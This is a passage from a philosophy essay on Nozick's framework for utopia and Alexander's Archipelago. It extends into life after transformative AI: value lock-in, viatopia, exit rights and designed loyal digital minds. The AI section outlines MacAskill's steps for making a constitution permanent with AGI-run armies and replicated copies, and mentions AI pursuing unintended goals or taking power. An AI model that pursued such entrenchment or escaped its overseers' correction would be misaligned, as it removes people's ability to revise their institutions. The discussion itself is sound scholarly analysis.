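Nozick considers someone whose community paid for their education on the explicit agreement that they would use their skills at home. He asks what such people owe if they leave and what they may take with them, but says only that the principles will be complicated. His theory of rights and his argument about utopia conflict here, as they did over the ten-year contract. Alexander would let people leave as soon as they decide to, and doesn't discuss promises.

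A village may never pay for a doctor's training if it can't hold her to a promise to stay, but enforcing such promises may let a village get its young people to sign away their freedom at eighteen. One compromise would be to let the doctor leave but make her repay the cost of her training. The repayment would need a limit, because a large enough debt would keep her from leaving.

### People no community will admit

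A right to leave a community doesn't oblige any other community to accept the person who leaves. In Nozick's model, no association admits a person who would take more than they give, so someone who needs expensive care has to rely on other people's generosity.

Others may be unwelcome because of prejudice. Nozick discusses landowners who all agree to exclude anyone who doesn't give to the poor. He thinks the agreement would collapse, even if they boycotted defectors, because some of them would get tempting offers to break it. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) casts doubt on this with the case of a town where all the white families agree not to hire, sell to or associate with the one black family, and shun any white family that refuses to take part. A family that defects then loses more than it gains, so the arrangement can last, although everyone is using only their freedom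 of association.

Alexander accepts that his principles allow racially separatist communities. He argues that they would be far better than historical segregation, in which a white-controlled government divided up the resources, because black communities would govern themselves and UniGov would protect them. He also suggests reparations and taxes on richer communities to support poorer ones. Someone whom no community will accept can always live in the capital or, with enough supporters, start a new community.

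The capital improves on Nozick, who guarantees such a person nothing. But if every other community admits only people who benefit it, the capital will fill up with those who need the most help. The other islands would then have to pay for the people they had turned away, or the capital would become a poor refuge.

### Communities that lose their richest members

In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Cal together produce 30 units a year. If they share equally, each gets 10. Ana's presence adds 14, so another pair who would gain as much from her can offer her 12 and still profit. If she accepts, Ben and Cal produce 16 and get 8 each. Nozick would let her leave, and he would not let anyone tax her new community to support the old one.

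Alexander is concerned with a narrower case, in which parents move to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children have grown up. Communities can refuse entry to people who are obviously taking advantage of them. UniGov might also make people who leave this way pay higher taxes in their new homes. The money could go to the old community, but then a woman who fled Christiantopia might have to subsidise her oppressors, so Alexander suggests UniGov could keep it.

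The tax would discourage free-riding without compensating the people left behind. It would also require officials to judge why a family had moved, when many would have moved for both their beliefs and the money. The tax is itself an exit cost. If Lena could otherwise move for free but owed UniGov 25, she would again stay. And the tax wouldn't stop Ana from leaving, because she hasn't exploited anybody and has just had a better offer.

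### Archipelago without the islands

In the last part of the essay, Alexander concedes that we have no empty frontier. He calls Archipelago an interesting exercise and doubts it is a practical solution, but he thinks existing societies could move towards it, starting by leaving harmless groups alone. He criticises a Canadian province for trying to deny accreditation to a conservative Christian law school, since students who disliked its rules could go to one of dozens of others.

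Alexander puts more hope in subcultures. He belongs to the rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning, and says he could move to the San Francisco Bay Area and live, work and date almost entirely within that community. Online, the moderators of the sites he uses already influence what he reads more than censorship laws do.

Online groups are easy to leave, so they come closer to Nozick's model than any island could. People can also belong to several at once, as in Kukathas's overlapping jurisdictions. But these groups don't run schools or police forces. A teenager with supportive friends online still has to live in her parents' house and follow her town's rules.

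In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user EverythingWrongWithSSC argues mainly that a utopia which needs a magician and empty land can teach us nothing about politics in our world. The critic also predicts that communities would split at every quarrel until they had one or two members each, but adds that self-sustaining communities would have to be large, and that people would put up with oppression to keep the goods a large community produces. Finally, the critic asks who would control UniGov's military and write its curriculum, and complains that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say.

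In the comments on the post, one reader replies that no model transfers completely to the real world, and that a good one clarifies the features that matter for a decision. Another says that Alexander wanted a standard for judging whether a change, such as California or Texas seceding, moves us towards or away from Archipelago. The critic answers that compulsory dog training would make sense in a world where all dogs are seven feet tall, but that it doesn't follow that we need it in ours.

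The replies answer the complaint about magic, since Alexander himself had said the scheme was impractical, but not the question about UniGov. He supposes that the islanders are patriotic about UniGov and that it never abuses its power. Because his model assumes a trustworthy authority, we can't use it to decide how much power to give one that might not be trustworthy.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to a group that has gone wrong. Members can use *exit*, by leaving, or *voice*, by voting, complaining or persuading others to change it. Archipelago relies almost entirely on exit. The writer Sarah Constantin accepts that exit is attractive, because it is quick and peaceful while voice means slow and messy politics. But Constantin argues that a group that breaks away always loses something, because big cities, common languages and leading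 universities are valuable partly because so many people share them. This is why reformers often want a dominant institution to include them. Gay couples campaigned for civil marriage, for example, because it already carried advantages that a new institution would have had to build from nothing.

Constantin contrasts empires with families. She calls any large structure with a few firm rules and wide freedom beneath them an empire, such as a social media site. Its members have little voice but can easily move between the groups inside it. Leaving the empire itself is difficult for them and barely affects the empire. In a family or a five-person company, everyone has a voice, and one departure can end the group. The same would be true of a small island, so its founders could lose their community if their neighbours used their right to leave.

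UniGov is an empire in this sense. Someone who dislikes Christiantopia can fly to another island, but UniGov's child-rearing laws apply on every island, and beyond the Archipelago there is only what Alexander calls the barbaric outside world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about actual states, since people who leave one end up under another. People therefore need voice against the authority that guarantees exit. Alexander gives the islanders no vote in UniGov, and Nozick leaves the question of how to control his central authority to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances.

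## The framework as a guide to life after transformative AI

### How values could become permanent

Every authority so far has consisted of people, who die, disagree and sometimes refuse orders. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could remove these limits. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that past rulers couldn't permanently set the future's course because they died, couldn't fully control what the next generation valued, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably pursue their goals without them.

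MacAskill thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can, would change this. Suppose a world government wants its constitution to last forever. It could:

1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give the AGI control of an army and police force made up of AI systems and robots;
3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all;
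4. reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goal.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design citizens who approve of them. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself.

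This is usually called lock-in. *AGI and lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. On this definition, a society can be locked in even if its rulers are able to change it, as long as they almost certainly won't. A government can also get there without planning for eternity, by using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

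Lock-in would stop Nozick's process of trying many communities and discarding the failures, because nobody could discard a failed constitution. MacAskill's recipe depends on developers being able to give an AGI a lasting goal and verify that the AGI has kept it. If they can't, an AGI might pursue some other goal, which would be little better for the framework. He isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he expects the variance in how good the future might be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power.

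### Why uncertainty favours a framework

Anyone unsure which values are right should worry about locking in a mistake, though someone who was sure might welcome lock-in. Nozick's framework lets people live by different values without first settling who is right.

Better advice may not settle people's disagreements. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people now agree about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim. Once everybody has plenty of both, people will turn to their ultimate aims, which differ. Even two people who both want to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of mind produces them most efficiently.

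However, uncertainty about which values are right doesn't by itself make many communities better than one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three value systems are equally likely to be right. A future devoted to the right one is worth 100, and any resources devoted to a wrong one are wasted. Picking one at random gives a one in three chance of 100, for an average of about 33. If value rises in proportion to resources, giving each system a third of the world's resources guarantees about 33. A cautious person might prefer the guarantee, but the average is the same.

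Dividing the resources does better on average if a third of them is enough to achieve, say, 80 of the possible 100, or if people can learn which values are right and move towards them. The case for the framework therefore depends on how many resources it takes to realize the right values, and on whether people will keep learning about values.

### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, published by Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill proposes that we aim for *viatopia*, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, even though we have yet to learn what that future is. A teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will keep options open. MacAskill thinks we should be equally modest, because the utopias of the past now look dystopian. But he also rejects simply solving the most urgent problems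 one by one, because advanced AI will raise many huge problems at once and we need some way to rank them.

In a footnote, he defines a viatopia numerically as a society whose expected value is at least 50 per cent of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

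If the best feasible outcome scores 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching 90 and a 40 per cent chance of reaching 0 has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies as a viatopia. If its chance of reaching 90 were only 50 per cent, its expected value would be 45 and it would not qualify. MacAskill has estimated that the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. If that estimate is roughly right, our own society is far from being a viatopia.

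The definition doesn't mention freedom or variety, so in principle a dictatorship could qualify if the dictator were likely enough to work out what is best and do it. MacAskill thinks a dictator is unlikely to do this, because people who seize power tend to be unusually cruel and have little reason to listen to objections. His definition also counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so someone who thinks a near-best future can't begin with a coup may rule out a dictatorship that began with one.

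In another footnote, MacAskill says that we could interpret Nozick's meta-utopia as a proposal for viatopia. He says Alexander's Archipelago and the "morally exploratory world" of his own book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) are similar. The main idea, at least in his own version, is that the best societies would gradually prevail because people could choose freely among them.

For MacAskill, a viatopia is a stage on the way to a better society, so if its inhabitants discovered the best kind of society, they might no longer need the framework. Nozick would be glad for everyone to move to that society, but he would keep the framework so that anyone who later changed their mind could leave. He can also be satisfied if people live in communities they would choose, whether or not those communities improve, but MacAskill can't, because a framework that didn't lead to something better would not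 be a viatopia.

### Would the best communities win?

MacAskill's hope has the same problem as Nozick's filter, which removes unpopular communities rather than bad ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse give more reasons for doubt, although they are not writing about Nozick. Some of those who suffer in a community can't leave or protest, such as the chickens that people kill at a rate of about 200 million a day. Future communities might also create digital servants who never complain.

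A community can also outgrow its rivals without being better. People who save more and have more children will end up with a larger share of the world. This might favour altruists, who have reason to save for the sake of others, but selfish or misguided people can be patient too.

We also can't count on people to recognise the best society when they see it. If there is an objectively correct morality, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most people to find it alien, and some may prefer not to learn what it demands. If there isn't, they see little reason why people who start with different moral views would come to agree.

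They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each would get nearly everything it wants. Or if one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could agree to create beings who have both.

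The framework suits such deals because it lets each side use its share as it likes. Under majority rule, the majority could instead ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries ban. To someone who cares only about pleasure, these drugs may be the best goods that money can buy.

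But trade achieves much less when each side wants all the resources for incompatible uses. Two religions that each want to fill every galaxy with temples to their own god have little to offer each other.

A worse problem is that bargaining invites threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob pays her. Nozick's central authority stops communities from attacking one another, but Alice could do all of this on her own land without attacking anyone else's community. With advanced AI, she might threaten to create millions of digital minds and make them suffer.

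If suffering matters more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that rival groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented these threats. To stop Alice, the framework would have to forbid some things that happen entirely inside a community, so it would also have to specify which beings can be wronged.

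### Who guarantees the exits?

Ben Norman (2026), in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, surveyed what writers on AI hope the future will be like. Norman posted the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good. It sorts the visions into five overlapping clusters. Viatopia belongs to one of them, and the framework's closest relatives belong to another, "liberal pluralist futures", in which nobody, however wise, may impose their values on others and the right to leave protects everyone from domination. According to Norman, these visions assume that:

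- people can still leave when an AI system, or whoever controls it, is vastly more capable than they are;
- groups that disagree about values can agree on the rules for living side by side;
- there is enough space and wealth for people to go elsewhere, and somebody can restrain anyone who wants all of it;
- competition won't gradually make every community the same.

Norman's most important criticism is that whoever protects the right to leave must be able to overrule every community, and nobody can leave that enforcer's jurisdiction. The inhabitants of Alexander's Archipelago had the same problem with UniGov. Norman thinks the problem probably doesn't defeat the framework, since liberal states already function despite it.

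Advanced AI makes the problem harder. The enforcer would have to be stronger than any community with its own AI, which would make it very dangerous in the wrong hands. Its police might be machines that never refuse an order. MacAskill's method for making a constitution permanent would also work for one that guarantees exit, so people who wanted to secure the framework would be tempted to use the same technology that makes lock-in possible.

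The freedom to leave a community may also be less useful in the far future, because someone who sets out for a community around another star might find on arrival that it had changed beyond recognition. Norman still finds liberal pluralism the most attractive of the visions, and hopes for technology that makes defence easier than attack, which would let communities rely less on a central enforcer. Norman accepts that if it doesn't arrive in time, power may concentrate anyway.

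### Walls that protect and walls that trap

Ramsahoye (2026) explains in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* that strong defences have their own danger. Ramsahoye also argues that Nozick's meta-utopia has become the nearest thing to a consensus about a good future among several overlapping research communities interested in AI. This reflects the views of those communities more than the hopes of the wider world. Norman admits that the visions in the survey come almost entirely from the same communities.

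Ramsahoye classifies possible futures by two variables. *Cultural integrity* is how well a community keeps its way of life as it takes in newcomers and raises children. *Permeability* is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Together they give four outcomes:

| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Communities keep their cultures** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: closed communities that nobody can leave | Meta-utopian uplift: distinct communities with free movement |
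| **Communities lose their cultures** | Cultural collapse: stagnation, with no outside influence to end it | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

Only meta-utopian uplift resembles the framework. The table shows what could go wrong, but gives no reason to think any outcome likely.

Ramsahoye and Nozick would disagree about a world in which everyone willingly adopts a single utopia. Ramsahoye counts this as a takeover, and a loss, because the world would miss out on other values. Nozick would not object if people chose it freely. Norman agrees with Nozick, but would object if competitive pressure or the infectiousness of an idea had effectively coerced people. Free choice may be hard to tell from coercion once AI can tailor propaganda to each person's weaknesses.

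In a subsection of the article, Aaron Aggarwal describes what he calls the symmetry problem. A community that fears such propaganda can close its borders and filter what its members read, but the same measures trap its members, silence dissent and keep out ideas it might learn from. If it opens up again, it is exposed to takeover. Aggarwal thinks the solution, if there is one, is selective defence. For instance, a community might block automated propaganda while letting its members talk to people who have left. But somebody would have to decide what counts as propaganda, and the community's leaders would be tempted to include every attractive description of life elsewhere.

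If attack proves easier than defence in this contest of ideas, Ramsahoye would exclude expansionist cultures from the system, or even eliminate them. This is harsher than Nozick's approach, which would restrain such cultures only if they used force. Destroying cultures for their ambitions would also cause much of the harm the framework is meant to prevent.

Ramsahoye also links meta-utopia with *pluralistic alignment*, but the two address different problems. Pluralistic alignment concerns how a single AI system should serve people who disagree. For example, a chatbot asked whether euthanasia is wrong might set out several positions or take account of the user's religion. Nozick's framework lets people who disagree live under different rules, perhaps with different AI systems. A dictator could provide a balanced chatbot to citizens who are forbidden to emigrate, and free communities could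 each train a dogmatic one. The two problems overlap if every community depends on the same AI system, because then nobody can escape its biases by moving.

### Minds made to stay

A community that can choose what its members want doesn't need to stop them from leaving. Suppose ten founders create a thousand conscious digital minds that can be happy or miserable, and design them to want, above all else, to stay and work for the founders. The founders let anyone leave, hide no alternatives and offer to pay for the journey, but nobody ever goes.

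Nozick kept such inhabitants out of his thought experiment by stipulation. A real framework would have to permit them or ban them.

If the framework permits these minds, the right to leave doesn't protect them, because they would never use it. Their founders can make life in the community as bad as they like without losing members, as an ordinary community eventually would. The community also passes Bader's test for a utopian community, since nobody would leave if moving were free. It could grow very fast by copying its members, and if the framework allocated votes or land by population, it might come to dominate the other communities.

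The founders might reply that parents also raise children to share their way of life, but children often rebel. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations whose views nobody has fixed too firmly in advance. He also notes that a dictator with designed citizens would not need to spy on them.

A ban on minds designed to be loyal to a community would need a precise definition, because anyone who creates a mind gives it some preferences, and a mind with none would have no reason to stay or leave. Nozick's rule also covers upbringing known to produce the desired loyalty, so a real government that applied it literally would forbid much religious education.

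A narrower law could ban minds that would want to stay however badly their community treated them. Inspectors could ask a mind what it would do if the founders were cruel, but it might not know. They could treat a copy of it cruelly to find out, but that would wrong the copy. The founders might also evade the law by creating minds that love drudgery and would leave only if the work ran out. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that digital minds might enjoy a kind of servitude that is still bad. Testing whether the minds want to leave would not reveal that their servitude is bad.

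Norman sees that the enforcer would have to control what kinds of mind anyone may create, and that somebody would have to decide which designs are acceptable. The enforcer would also have to judge which programs are conscious, since a program that feels nothing needs no right to leave.

The narrower law still seems better than none, because without it founders can manufacture consent, and the right to leave doesn't protect those who most need protection. But the law takes the framework far beyond a minimal state, and it depends on a judgement about when a preference is really someone's own.

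An adult who alters their own mind so that their faith can never waver is a different case, because they existed before the change and could agree to it. Nozick accepted that people may sell themselves into slavery, so he could hardly object to this choice. MacAskill worries about people like this who also hold lasting power.

### Is the framework itself a lock-in?

Exit is secure only if the rules that protect it last. Norman points out the awkward result that a rule against permanent rules must itself be permanent. By Finnveden and colleagues' definition, a secure framework would lock in one feature of the future, that no community may impose its way of life on others, but would leave open how people live.

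The best argument against fixing even this much is that nobody can escape a mistake in the framework by moving to another community. Suppose its founders wrongly decide that digital minds are not persons. Every community would then be allowed to own them, and those that profit from it would resist any change. Or suppose star systems are easy to defend and the founders let whoever arrives first keep them. People would still be free to leave their communities, but most of the universe would already have owners, and MacAskill thinks such a division could last indefinitely.

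Norman answers that if we have to lock something in, it should be whatever leaves the most options open. A community that chooses badly harms mainly its own members, whereas someone who spreads the wrong values across the universe can't undo it. Waiting takes time, but it lets us correct our mistakes. Norman adds that the framework need not be strictly permanent. Like a constitution, it could be hard but not impossible to amend, though Norman concedes that a rule may be so hard to change that it is locked in in practice.

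Norman's case is the stronger one when the alternative is a single creed for everybody. It is weaker against a framework that people can revise, but revision is risky too, because a majority large enough to recognise digital minds as persons might also be large enough to abolish the right to leave. The founders could reduce this risk by making that right easier to extend than to take away. That would help the digital minds but not latecomers who want a star system, because someone else would have to give one up.
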